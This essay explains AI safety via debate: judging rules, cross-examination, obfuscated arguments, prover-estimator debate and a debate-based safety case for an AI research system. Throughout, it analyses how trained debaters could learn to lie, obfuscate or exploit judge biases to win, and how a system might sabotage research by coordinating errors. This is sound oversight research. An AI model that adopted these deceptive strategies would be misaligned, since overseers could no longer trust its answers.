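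He rejected a rule that the first debater to say something false loses, though he initially thought it would work, because it makes explaining less the safer choice. Suppose one debater says the total is 92 and refuses to elaborate, while its opponent says 91 and gives two subtotals. The opponent has made two more claims that can be attacked, and the rule doesn't oblige anyone to split the list. He also rejected the school-debate convention that a statement stands unless somebody refutes it, because it favours whoever speaks last.

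How serious these problems are depends on the format. If the designer assigns the sides in advance, the judge has no reason to trust the first speaker, and Demski agreed that this greatly reduced his concerns. The problems apply more directly to debates between a proposer and a critic, where a judge who has seen the proposer do well may stop checking. For early training, Vanessa Kosoy, who defended honest voting in the same exchange, suggested starting the debaters on records of human debates so that they don't have to learn from wins and losses alone. Today's language models already have a similar start, since they can argue competently before any debate training.

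### What the judge can infer from silence

Christiano replied to Demski by proposing how the judge should treat claims that neither debater challenges. If N + 1 steps remain and neither debater challenges anything, the judge should give the best answer assuming the debaters could have defended each of their statements in an N-step debate. If no steps remain, the judge makes the best guess available.

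Suppose Alice says that the two halves of the list add up to 50 and 41, and Bob challenges neither figure. The judge can't add four numbers, but can infer that Bob didn't expect to win by challenging her, accept both subtotals, and add them. Refusing to explain is no longer a safe strategy, because under Christiano's rule a debater who justifies an answer beats one who neither justifies its own nor challenges the other's. False subtotals may get through at first, but once opponents learn to challenge them, a debater needs true ones.

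Christiano conceded that the judge's assumption is wrong at the start of training. Even at the end of training, the judge can infer from silence only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. He called it an open research question how much a judge can conclude from knowing that a claim would survive N steps. His answer for when few steps are left was "not much", and he thought the judge should then prefer "I don't know, but I suspect it's 91" to "it's definitely 91". Demski pointed out that debaters who know when the debate will end can save an indefensible claim for the last turn, so he suggested ending debates at random times.

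Silence is also misleading if a flaw exists but nobody can find it. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Geoffrey Irving described human debates over physics problems in which the dishonest debater won with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the mistake. The honest debater could say only that there must be one somewhere. The liar could reply that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it, and a judge following Christiano's rule would have to agree.

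### Narrowing the dispute

Christiano referred Demski to the rules that Barnes and colleagues had worked out at OpenAI. They had begun with free-form debates, and found them unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on each. They wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Their rules were roughly these:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Both make their case at the same time, in two to four short statements.
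2. Each debater lists objections to the other's case.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections it has received. Those it concedes become part of its own case.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round.
5. Once the debaters reach a fixed number of rounds, or have nothing left to challenge, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

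In the worked example, the debaters first dispute whether there are eight or nine primes up to 20, then whether there are four or five up to 10, and finally whether there are one or two between 5 and 10. Anyone can settle the last question. The judge has to decide whether the claim with the objection added is "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone. So truth and usefulness both still count, but by the last round there is very little the judge could get wrong.

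Both debaters have to make a case and attack their opponent's. Barnes and colleagues required this because debates seemed to go worse when the dishonest debater framed the problem and the honest one could only criticize that framing.

The judge also has to assume that at least one debater is completely honest. If both debaters accept a claim, the judge takes it as true, and a debater caught lying loses. Spotting a lie is often much easier than weighing two whole cases. The assumption will sometimes be false, since both debaters may be lying. Barnes and colleagues argue that this doesn't change the best strategy, because a debater should still choose honesty if complete honesty beats every kind of dishonesty. But they worry that the judge may give no credit for lying less, which would leave a beginner little to learn from. One commenter suggested that lying less should still help, because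 the debater who lies more will usually get caught first. The commenter added that much depends on how far judges reward corrections on irrelevant points.

Barnes and colleagues were less confident about conceded objections. They told judges to assume that each one was more likely than not to be valid, but were "pretty sure" that this assumption was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection more likely than that to succeed, even a bad one. The honest debater may then concede a bad objection because contesting it looks riskier.

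### Questioning an earlier copy

Cutting arguments into short pieces made them ambiguous. Suppose Bob says that when the air escapes, the ice sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the glass overflows. If he means the displacement of the ice alone, it does increase, but the air no longer pushes any water aside, so the total is unchanged and the glass doesn't overflow. If he means the ice and the air together, an increase would cause a spill, but their combined displacement stays the same.

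Bob can use whichever meaning suits him. If Alice denies that the displacement increases, he can say he meant the ice, and if she denies that the glass will overflow, he can say he meant the ice and the air. Barnes and colleagues found this problem in a debate about an iceberg in a tub, where the honest debater could not reliably explain the trick in the space allowed. The judge can't simply penalise vague language, because honest debaters limited to 250 characters are vague too.

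Their solution was cross-examination. Alice can question a copy of Bob that has seen the debate only up to the point when he made the claim. She asks the copy whether "displacement" includes the air.

- If the copy consistently says yes, she attacks the claim that the displacement increases.
- If it consistently says no, she attacks the step from there to the overflow.
- If its answers vary, she shows the judge the contradiction.

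She can ask about ten times and choose which answer to quote. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the parts she quotes. If the copy evades a question about some point, she can quote the evasion when Bob later relies on that point.

Human debaters can't be copied as AI debaters easily can, so they agreed to go back and replay part of the debate if one of them had changed an answer to suit what came later. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical cases but thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it. They also suspected that the game had no equilibrium. When both debaters are copies of one model, each has to be unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing with its own earlier copies, which could make training unstable.

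### Right answers for wrong reasons

Under these rules, a debater with the right answer can lose by defending it badly. Irving and colleagues accepted this in 2018. They suggested that judges should punish a misleading statement if the opponent exposes it, even when this leaves the original question unanswered. They also thought a debater should need to refute only one of an opponent's arguments. Competitive debaters lose marks for leaving points unanswered, but answering every point would make an AI debate very long.

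They expected some judges to find this rule unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may still be tempted to believe the moving one. The rule also needs adjusting for conclusions that rest on several pieces of weak evidence, since an opponent can easily find fault with any one piece. Irving and colleagues would have debaters say how confident they are in each piece, and allow an attack only where debaters have overstated their confidence.

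Suppose Alice says the water level stays the same because the bubble keeps the ice afloat. Bob replies, correctly, that ice floats without a bubble. A judge who punishes exposed errors rules against Alice and rewards Bob's wrong answer. A judge who looks only at the final answer can still choose Alice's. Choosing Alice's answer is clearly better for the woman with the table, but the effect on training depends on what else Alice could have said. If she could have given the real explanation, losing teaches her to keep her answer and explain it correctly next time. If she knows the answer but not the reason, losing teaches her to choose an answer that is easier to defend.

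Barnes and colleagues ran into a case like this with a question about slinkies. Videos showed what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the researchers could easily find a convincing explanation of why. The researchers decided to avoid such questions because they did not expect debate to work when a debater's only argument is that people have seen it happen.

AI systems may know a lot this way. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, acknowledge that some truths may be knowable only through rules of thumb learned from many examples. They think this could be a problem particularly in AI research, where people often find it hard to justify their sense of which ideas are promising. Their paper, written largely at AISI, sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting.

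Telling the judge to overlook bad reasoning helps with correct but badly argued answers only if the judge can check them some other way, such as against a video or an answer key. Otherwise the judge has only the arguments, and a badly argued correct answer looks much like a badly argued wrong one. Judging the final answer alone therefore makes most sense where somebody can check it.

### True, but no help to anyone

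A judge who cares only about correctness encourages debaters to say less on open questions, where they can choose how much to say, because a vaguer answer is safer. Nobody can refute "the level will rise, fall or stay the same". If Bob gives that answer, Alice can at best draw by answering "it will stay the same", and she loses if the judge doubts her, so she does better to copy him. With enough training, both debaters might give answers that are always true but useless.

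Fixing the possible answers in advance prevents this, because the debater must then commit to one, such as "fall", "rise" or "stay the same". Recent experiments that ask the judge only about correctness, including those by Carro and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, have mostly used questions with definite answers. Good results on such questions would not show that designers can ignore usefulness when people ask for explanations or advice.

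Empty answers can look like honest admissions of ignorance. Suppose nobody has said whether the water in the glass is salty. If it is, the level will rise when the floating ice melts, because salt water is denser than fresh water and the ice displaces a smaller volume of it than the ice will melt into. The woman learns which fact is missing and what follows from it if the answer is "It depends on whether the water is salty; if it is, the level will rise," but she learns nothing from "It depends on the conditions."

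Irving and colleagues require a debater to justify its ignorance, which separates the two answers. Bob can defeat the first by showing that the water came from the tap. If he can't, that answer should beat a confident "it will stay the same". He can defeat the second just by asking which conditions are meant.

Buhl and colleagues also want the AI's work to be informative as well as true. In their plan, an AI system writes research papers, and a version of the same model, trained as a checker, debates each one. Their suggested questions include whether a paper contains untrue claims and whether it is informative relative to what the developers asked. A paper full of true platitudes would fail on the second question. The developers use a paper only if it passes in every one of several debates.

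### Truth first, usefulness second

A designer who wants answers to be both true and useful could have the judge take "the most useful true thing" literally, putting truth first. This is how that would work for four answers about the glass if the judge knew the facts.

| Answer | Judged on correctness alone | Judged on usefulness alone | Truth first, then usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will spill, so use a saucer | Loses | Strong | Eliminated |
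| The level will rise, fall or stay the same | Ties with the other true answers | Weakest | Last of the true answers |
| The level will stay the same | Ties with the other true answers | Moderate | Second |
| The level will stay the same, but a cold glass drips on the outside, so use a saucer | Ties with the other true answers | Strong | Wins |

Bob's advice about the saucer turned out to be good, though not for the reason he gave. Only a judge who considers both truth and usefulness has grounds to prefer the last answer to all the others.

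Real judges are unsure of the facts, so the winner can depend on how the designer combines the tests for correctness and usefulness. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 70% chance that the level will stay the same, as Alice says, and a 30% chance that it will rise, as Bob says. Alice's plain answer gets 3 out of 10 for usefulness, and Bob's gets 8. If the designer multiplies probability by usefulness, Alice scores 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and Bob scores 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so Bob wins with an answer the judge thinks is probably false.

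Now suppose the judge rules out every answer that isn't more than 50% likely to be true. Only Alice's answer remains. Two contradictory answers can't both be more than 50% likely, so the judge would never choose between them based on usefulness. The judge can use usefulness only to choose between answers that could both be true, like the last two in the table.

A lower bar would be risky. At 25%, both answers would pass and Bob would win on usefulness. His false answer would only have to seem possible, whereas in a vote on correctness alone it would have to seem more likely than the truth. Leaving usefulness out altogether would be better than setting the bar too low.

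A bar as high as 90% creates a different problem because neither answer meets it. The designer could call the debate a draw, but then the debaters would learn nothing from the hardest questions. Giving the win to a debater who has shown that the question can't be settled would fit better with what Irving and colleagues say about ignorance.

The 50% bar still fails if Bob persuades the judge that a spill is 60% likely, and a judge who likes the idea of a saucer may be easier to persuade. One precaution would be to have a separate judge decide what is true without seeing the recommendations. That would not help with answers that are accurate but misleading. Buhl and colleagues warn that debates about whether a paper contains untrue claims could miss subtly misleading true statements or poor framing. Such an answer would not be ruled out as false, and may then score well on usefulness because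 of what it leaves out. The judge can penalize the omission only if the opponent points it out.

Bob's advice also has some merit, even if he is probably wrong about the water, because a 30% chance of a spill makes it sensible to put a saucer under the glass. But it would be a mistake to reward him for saying that the glass will spill. A designer can avoid this by making "should she use a saucer?" a separate question. Irving and colleagues intend debate for proposed actions as well as for factual questions.

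### Questions that turn on values

Whether the saucer is worth fetching depends on both the chance of a spill and how much the woman minds a mark on her table. Many practical questions mix facts and values like this. One sample question in the 2018 paper is whether to interview a job applicant called Eve, given her résumé and links to her past work. Debaters can establish whether she has done similar work before, but it is less clear how they could settle whether a career break should count against her.

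The judge's task is easiest when somebody has already settled the values. If the employer says that experience matters most, debaters can argue about who has the most relevant experience, and the judge can treat that as a question of fact. "Correct" then means correct given what the employer wants. But employers rarely spell out everything they want, and a debater can fill the gaps with whatever suits its side.

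Correctness could also mean what the judge would conclude after hearing every relevant argument. On this view, the judge's present opinion can be wrong, so debaters have something to aim for besides agreeing with it. But nobody can look up what the judge would conclude. And if the judge would still be prejudiced against career breaks after hearing every argument, this definition would make the prejudice correct. Someone who believes in moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks can avoid that result, but has no agreed way to check a verdict against them.

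If the designer doesn't choose a definition, the judge's verdict is the only standard, and debaters rewarded for winning will learn what the judge likes. That may be acceptable when a traveller asks where to go on vacation, since the right answer depends largely on the traveller's own tastes. It is harder to accept in Eve's case, because she, not the judge, has to live with the result.

Irving and colleagues admitted that a person could easily believe debate works for distinguishing cat pictures from dog pictures and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They wondered whether arguments could move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. They suggested choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased, and measuring whether the bias changes as the debate grows from one step to two or three. Researchers could do this without a full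 theory of moral correctness, as long as they agreed that the unaided answers were biased.

Buhl and colleagues' safety case covers an AI system that does AI research inside a company. They restrict it to conceptual and empirical questions and leave out value judgements because they expect human judges to have fewer shared biases about AI research than about moral or emotional matters. They still expect some cognitive biases and faulty reasoning, and think that getting good enough human judgements will be one of the hardest parts of the case. They also define honesty as giving correct answers, so a question without a clear correct answer would not fit their argument.

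Even there, the line between factual questions and value judgements is hard to draw. One copy of the system is supposed to help developers prioritise research directions, and debaters could argue about how long each project would take and what it would probably find. But choosing between a safe project with a modest result and a risky one with a large potential result also depends on how much risk the company wants to take. Buhl and colleagues would have developers log and monitor the questions to keep them within scope, so somebody would have to notice when a request for a research plan had become one for a value judgement.

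## When does winning a debate coincide with being correct?

Even when a designer asks the judge which answer is correct, a win reward still reinforces only winning, so whether debaters learn to give correct answers depends on whether correct answers win. Irving and colleagues based their hopes on what they called the central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

Irving and colleagues hoped that debate would have honest equilibria if the claim held. In an equilibrium, neither debater can gain by changing only its own strategy. In an honest one, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could and look for details the other had missed. The researchers also hoped that such debaters would be about as capable as AI systems trained without safety measures.

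### What makes honesty pay

The central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the reward depends on the judge's verdict, so a lie that is easy to refute can still win if the judge likes it enough. Training favours honesty only if the best true answer beats the best false one more than half the time.

Suppose two equally skilled debaters both know which answer is true, and let p be the chance that the true answer wins when they disagree. If they give the same answer, each wins half the time. A debater's chances of winning are then as follows.

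| | Opponent gives the true answer | Opponent gives the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debater gives the true answer | 50% | p |
| Debater gives the false answer | 1 − p | 50% |

Whatever the opponent does, the true answer is the better choice if p is above 50%, and the false answer is better if p is below 50%. In the second case, both debaters end up giving the false answer, so neither refutes it. A small change in the judge's habits can therefore greatly change what debaters learn if it moves p across 50%.

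It also matters that p refers to the best false answer, because there are usually many ways to be wrong, and a debater in training can keep trying them until it finds the one that most persuades this judge. Showing that honest debaters can refute typical lies would therefore not be enough.

### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A woman wants to knock down the wall between her kitchen and dining room, and asks whether it is holding up the floor above. Alice says it is, which is correct. Bob says it isn't, so she can go ahead. Three things affect the judge:

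- **Evidence.** Alice points out that there is another wall directly above this one.
- **Appeal.** Bob's answer lets the woman have the kitchen she wants.
- **Refutation.** Bob claims that the floor beams run alongside the wall, and Alice produces a photograph of them resting on it.

Suppose these combine in a simple way:

log-odds that the true answer wins = evidence + refutation − appeal

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the true answer's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. Zero means an even chance, and a positive number means the true answer is more likely to win than lose. Log-odds of L correspond to a winning probability of 1 / (1 + e^−L).

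| | Evidence | Refutation | Appeal | Log-odds | True answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice can't refute Bob | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 27% |
| Alice refutes Bob | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | +1.0 | 73% |
| Alice refutes Bob, but the judge is asked which answer is more useful | 0.5 | 2 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 38% |

In the last row, the designer changes only the question, and asking about usefulness doubles the weight the judge puts on appeal. Alice's photograph is as good as before, but lying is again the better choice unless her refutation is worth more than 2.5. With enough training, both debaters would go from saying that the wall must stay to saying that it can go.

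A designer can therefore try to strengthen refutations or to weaken appeal. Most of the theory of debate is about refutation.

### How far a weak judge can reach

Irving and colleagues borrowed their main theoretical argument from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The problems that this judge can settle depend on how long the debate is:

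- With no debate, the judge has to solve the problem alone. These problems form the class P.
- With one statement, Alice proposes a solution and the judge checks it, as one might check a completed sudoku. This gives the class NP.
- With two statements, Alice's proposal has to survive every possible reply from Bob.
- If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the solution takes.

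Their example of a PSPACE problem is counting the primes below a very large number. Numbers of up to 40 binary digits give about a trillion candidates. The debaters halve the disputed range at each step, as in Demski's example of adding a list. After about 40 steps they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Bob can't win if Alice's first total was right, so her best strategy is to give the right total.

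This only works because the judge never makes a mistake and Bob can always tell which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy and say that debate still has to be tested with people. They infer that above some threshold of judging ability, debate is limited mainly by how capable the debaters are, but they don't know whether people are above that threshold. Because the debate follows one line of argument to one final question, a judge who gets that question wrong gets everything above it wrong too.

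The judge also needs something to check. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

### When the debate is too short

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled debates in which the judge may run out of patience before hearing everything relevant. Both debaters know the true state of the world. They choose their answers simultaneously, then take turns arguing. The debate error is the distance between the winning answer and the truth. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if this error is zero in every possible state of the world when both debaters play optimally.

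They then studied a simple version called feature debate:

1. The world is a list of facts, each represented by a number from 0 to 1. The correct answer is also a number from 0 to 1, and depends on some of these facts.
2. Each debater has N turns, and reveals one fact per turn. The model leaves out lies about facts, because the judge could check a disputed fact and punish the liar.
3. The judge estimates the answer from the facts revealed.
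4. Each debater loses by the distance between its own answer and the judge's estimate, and gains by the distance between its opponent's answer and that estimate.

If the correct answer depends on at most N facts, the debate is truth-promoting. Either debater can reveal all of those facts alone, so neither can stop the judge from reaching the correct answer, and a debater who gives any other answer does worse. But if the answer depends on even one more fact, the error can be as large as possible.

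Suppose the woman with the kitchen wall asks whether her whole house is sound. It is sound only if ten things, such as the roof, the wiring and the drains, are all in order. All ten are, but the judge starts out giving each an independent 50% chance of being in order. Alice says the house is sound and shows the judge one of the ten on each turn. Bob says it isn't and uses his turns to describe the front door.

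| Turns for each debater | Judge's final belief that the house is sound |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 7 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 | 100% |

After three turns each, the judge is over 99% sure of the wrong answer, even though neither debater has said anything false. Alice draws with nine turns and needs all ten to win. Kovařík and Carey call questions like this unfair because one side needs a much longer argument than the other.

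Other questions make the debate unstable. One example is whether a hall light is on when it has several switches, each of which flips it between on and off. A judge who knows the position of every switch but one still can't tell whether the light is on. If the judge expects most switches to be down, each switch that turns out to be up reverses the judge's opinion, so the verdict depends on who spoke last.

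A debater can also stall. Bob might reveal that there is an old mine under the house. Builders filled it in years ago, but Alice has to spend a turn showing this, and Bob may have more surprises like it. If the judge runs out of patience before she has answered them all, she never gets to discuss the roof.

Kovařík and Carey suggest detecting such failures by reversing the speaking order. If this changes the debaters' rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. Carro and colleagues found this sort of result in their 2025 experiments, where the second speaker had an advantage, though the questions had no correct answers. However, passing the test is little evidence that a debate is truth-promoting. In the house example, the order makes no difference and the judge is still badly wrong.

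Their model comes closest to the invented formula when each fact is independent evidence for or against an answer. The judge's log-odds start at some prior value, rise with each fact in favour and fall with each fact against. Each debater does best by using their strongest facts. Suppose the judge starts at zero, the true answer has ten facts that each add 0.4, and the false answer has two that each subtract 1. All the facts together give log-odds of 2, or an 88% chance that the true answer is right. With two turns each, the debaters present facts that add 0.8 and subtract 2, so the judge gives the true answer only a 23% chance. With five turns each, the judge finds both answers equally likely. Short debates therefore favour whichever side can make its case with a few strong facts.

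Adding the facts up like this is a mistake if they aren't independent, for example if ten reports all rely on one survey. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly warns that AI systems doing research may produce unusually correlated results because they share weights and training data, and that even correct results can add up to an overconfident conclusion about safety.

### What silence gives away

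The judge in Kovařík and Carey's house example is impatient and also naive, in that it treats the revealed facts as if nobody had chosen them. A more sceptical judge would wonder why Bob talks about the front door when he could win by naming one fault. If Bob knows the state of the whole house, his failure to name a fault suggests there isn't one, and the judge could side with Alice after a single turn.

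Economists were asking how much scepticism a decision-maker needs long before AI debate. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They assumed that the decision-maker could verify whatever the parties provided. Their answer depends on the decision-maker:

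- Someone sophisticated, who knows which facts matter and what the parties want, may not need competition at all. If a lone house seller says nothing about the roof, such a buyer will assume the worst.
- For someone unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not enough in general.
- If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, though, competition can reduce or even eliminate the need for prior knowledge and sophistication.
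- In other settings, the decision-maker needs both competing parties and a sceptical attitude.

Debate is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) explains why this helps. If each side can reveal everything, neither will settle for less than it would get from full disclosure, so neither can get more. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) finds that when disclosure is free and nobody can submit evidence that rules out the truth, adding a competitor to a single informant never leaves the decision-maker worse off.

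These results are encouraging for debates about documents or photographs, where the judge can see the evidence. They are less relevant if Alice has three turns and ten things to show, because she can't threaten to reveal everything.

### Flaws that neither side can find

When neither debater can find the flaw in an argument, as in the human debates over physics problems, a judge can infer little from their failure to point one out. Researchers call such an argument obfuscated. Both debaters may know that it has a flaw, but locating the flaw would take more computation than either can manage.

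*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a number made by multiplying two enormous primes. A well-known test quickly shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Finding them is so hard that some encryption relies on the difficulty.

Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that she is lying about at least one range, but not which. He picks one, she divides it into ten again, and so on. If there is one false statement at each level and Bob can only guess, he has a 1 in 10 chance of picking the false one each time. His chance of doing so at all five levels is 1 in 100,000, so Alice almost always wins, even though both of them know that her claim is false.

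The judge can't solve the obfuscation problem by ruling against Alice whenever Bob fails to find a flaw, because Bob would also fail to find one in a correct argument. An earlier version of debate avoided obfuscation by having debaters write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a significant sacrifice, since much of debate's appeal is that the judge and debaters can look at only a small part of a large argument.

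### Paying Alice for finding Bob's mistakes

Their own solution, prover-estimator debate, changes what each side has to do to earn its reward. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the case for it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The next round is about that subclaim.

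If Bob gives a claim probability p and Alice says this is too low, she receives v − p, where v is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if false. If she says it is too high, she receives p − v. Bob's reward is the negative of hers. In the last round, v comes from human judgement. In earlier rounds, it comes from Bob's own estimates for the next set of subclaims, so Alice can also earn a reward by catching him in an inconsistency.

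This happens to Alice's argument about the prime number. Bob says that exactly one of her ten statements is false and that he doesn't know which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know either. If she picks a statement at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Saying that 90% is too high also gives her an average of zero. Bob therefore no longer has to find the false statement, as long as his probabilities reflect his uncertainty about which one it is.

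Alice also receives a small reward at the start if her answer matches one drawn at random according to Bob's opening estimate. Bob can run the quick test himself, so he says that the number is almost certainly not prime. Alice therefore gets this reward if she tells the truth but not if she lies.

A dishonest Bob can also use this trick against a sound argument. Suppose Alice has a proof with ten steps, all correct and necessary. Bob again says that one of the ten is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice correctly says that this is too low and gains 0.1, but Bob loses only 0.1 for casting complete doubt on a correct conclusion. With a thousand steps, he would lose only 0.001.

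To deal with this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for any ε, a chance of error of at most ε in each subclaim produces a chance of error of at most ρ × ε in the conclusion. The ten-step proof has a ρ of 10, because a 10% doubt about each step can amount to complete doubt about the result. A proof with a thousand steps has a ρ of 1,000.

An argument that rests on many separate pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Their example is whether most studies of a drug show that it works. If eight out of twelve do, two of the eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority. Bob would have to give each of the eight a 25% chance of being wrong, which makes ρ equal to 4. ρ is still 4 with 1,200 studies in the same proportions, so Bob can't get by with a smaller doubt about each study by spreading his doubts over more of them.

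The rewards grow by a factor of ρ from each round to the next, so that catching Bob late makes up for anything Alice lost earlier. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results for an argument with d levels:

- If Alice is honest, her argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim in it, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob with not much more computing power who can hold her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly.

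Alice can therefore increase her reward only by being right more often, even though the trainer has no truth labels. At equilibrium, she answers almost all questions correctly, provided that stable arguments she can answer exist for almost all of them. In this equilibrium, Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then gives his best response.

The method is also more practical than random guessing. With ten subclaims at each of five levels, a Bob who guesses randomly would need around 100,000 training debates to find a flaw. If ρ is 4, the method needs only about a thousand to produce a useful difference in rewards.

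One serious limit is that the protocol rejects a correct answer if the only argument Alice knows for it is a long chain in which every link matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake. They suggest that debaters might have to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate only for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

The computing power their proof allows Bob also rises steeply with the number of subclaims he assesses at once. One factor in the formula is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten. The proof builds Bob using the true answers, so it shows that a good enough Bob exists but not how to train him. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of the authors found and corrected the error.

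In every version, the final decision is made by a human judge, who is assumed to be correct in the theorem. Breaking a question into small parts may make the judge less likely to favor an answer because she likes it, since the woman who wants a bigger kitchen probably has no strong feelings about where a particular beam ends. But if she is convinced that a thin wall can't carry any weight, she will give the wrong verdict in a debate that ends with that question.

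### The safety case and its human judges

Buhl and colleagues wrote their safety case for a company's AI research system with prover-estimator debate in mind. It rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Its error rate stays low after deployment, because developers keep training it through debate.
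4. A system with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The last claim allows the developers to accept a system that is only mostly correct. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions before the developers reset it, and 1% of them, or 10, are bad. If sabotaging a research project takes at least 50 bad actions, then 10 are not enough, even if each is as harmful as possible. This reasoning fails if the system can coordinate its errors across resets.

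The claim that equilibrium play is mostly correct requires winning to coincide with being right. Buhl and colleagues can't check answers against the truth to support this claim, so they imagine a procedure that would take too much work to carry out, in which debaters produce every possible argument and counterargument and people judge every line of debate to its end. They need to show that a real debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are nearly always true.

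Obfuscated arguments are the main reason a single debate might reach a different answer from the full procedure, which would expose a hidden flaw that the debate might miss. Whether the full procedure's answers are true depends on the people judging it. Buhl and colleagues assume that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions that debaters put to people. They are concerned about systematic errors, such as a shared preference for the more pleasing answer. Since a model trained to imitate people would do much of the judging, they also need to show that it doesn't add systematic errors of its own.

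They propose testing human judges in trial debates. In mathematics, researchers could compare the verdicts with known answers, but good results there might not carry over to other subjects. In those subjects, they could look for known biases but would miss any that nobody has thought of. It is also unclear how small the systematic error would have to be.

Prover-estimator debate also lacks cross-examination, so a debater might change the meaning of a word between subclaims without being caught. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques.

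*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to work out how to reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers have tended to use one to justify a system they have already built. The criticism suggests that a proof about equilibria would be only a small part of the safety case those engineers would expect, although it doesn't affect the theory of debate.

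### Letting Bob overrule the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looked for a way to relax the assumption about human judges. Suppose people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Alice tries to establish a statement and Bob tries to refute it. Irving proposes letting Bob replace the human judge's answers with his own on any set of questions he chooses, as long as the set makes up at most ε of all questions.

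Suppose Alice is now dishonest and claims that the kitchen wall can be removed. Her case depends on the judge's belief that thin walls never carry weight, so it fails when Bob overrules the judge on questions about thin walls. If she instead argues truthfully that the wall must stay, Bob can attack that case in the same way, for instance by overruling the judge on questions about floor beams. She then needs other evidence, such as the architect's plans. When the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win at equilibrium only with an argument that would still hold if any fraction ε of the judge's answers were wrong.

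The rule depends on how one counts questions. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may ask very different ones, most of which could fall within that 1%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a similar effect in AI research, where training concentrates a system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Developers can watch trained debaters to see which questions they ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those questions correctly.

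Bob would also have to fix his set of questions in advance, and the set would be too long to write down. Irving suggests copying Bob at the start and asking the copy, each time a question comes up, whether to overrule the judge. The developers would reset the copy after every question and test it on a sample of ordinary questions to make sure it didn't overrule the judge too often. But the copy would need to have thought through a great deal before the debate began.

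In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε when there are no true answers to compare people's answers with. He also worried that Bob could pick his set after seeing the question. The answers that matter to one question are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob might overrule every one of them, and Alice could then prove only what she could prove without the judge.

Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by giving larger teams of experts more time, and use those answers to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on the work they wanted from it, and then lower it slightly. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by how cautious the system can be while still making progress, instead of by how often people are wrong.

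## Can the reward be tied to the truth instead of to winning?

Letting Bob overrule the judge makes the judge's mistakes less useful to a liar, but the debaters' reward still depends on the verdict. For some questions, the designer also has a truth label, so the reward can depend on the label, the verdict, or both. The choice matters most when the judge is wrong.

### What each rule pays

Suppose someone asks how many days February had in 1900. Alice, the proposer, says 28. She is right, because a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Bob, the critic, can concede, or he can object that 1900 is divisible by 4, so February must have had 29 days. A judge who doesn't know the 400 rule may well agree with him.

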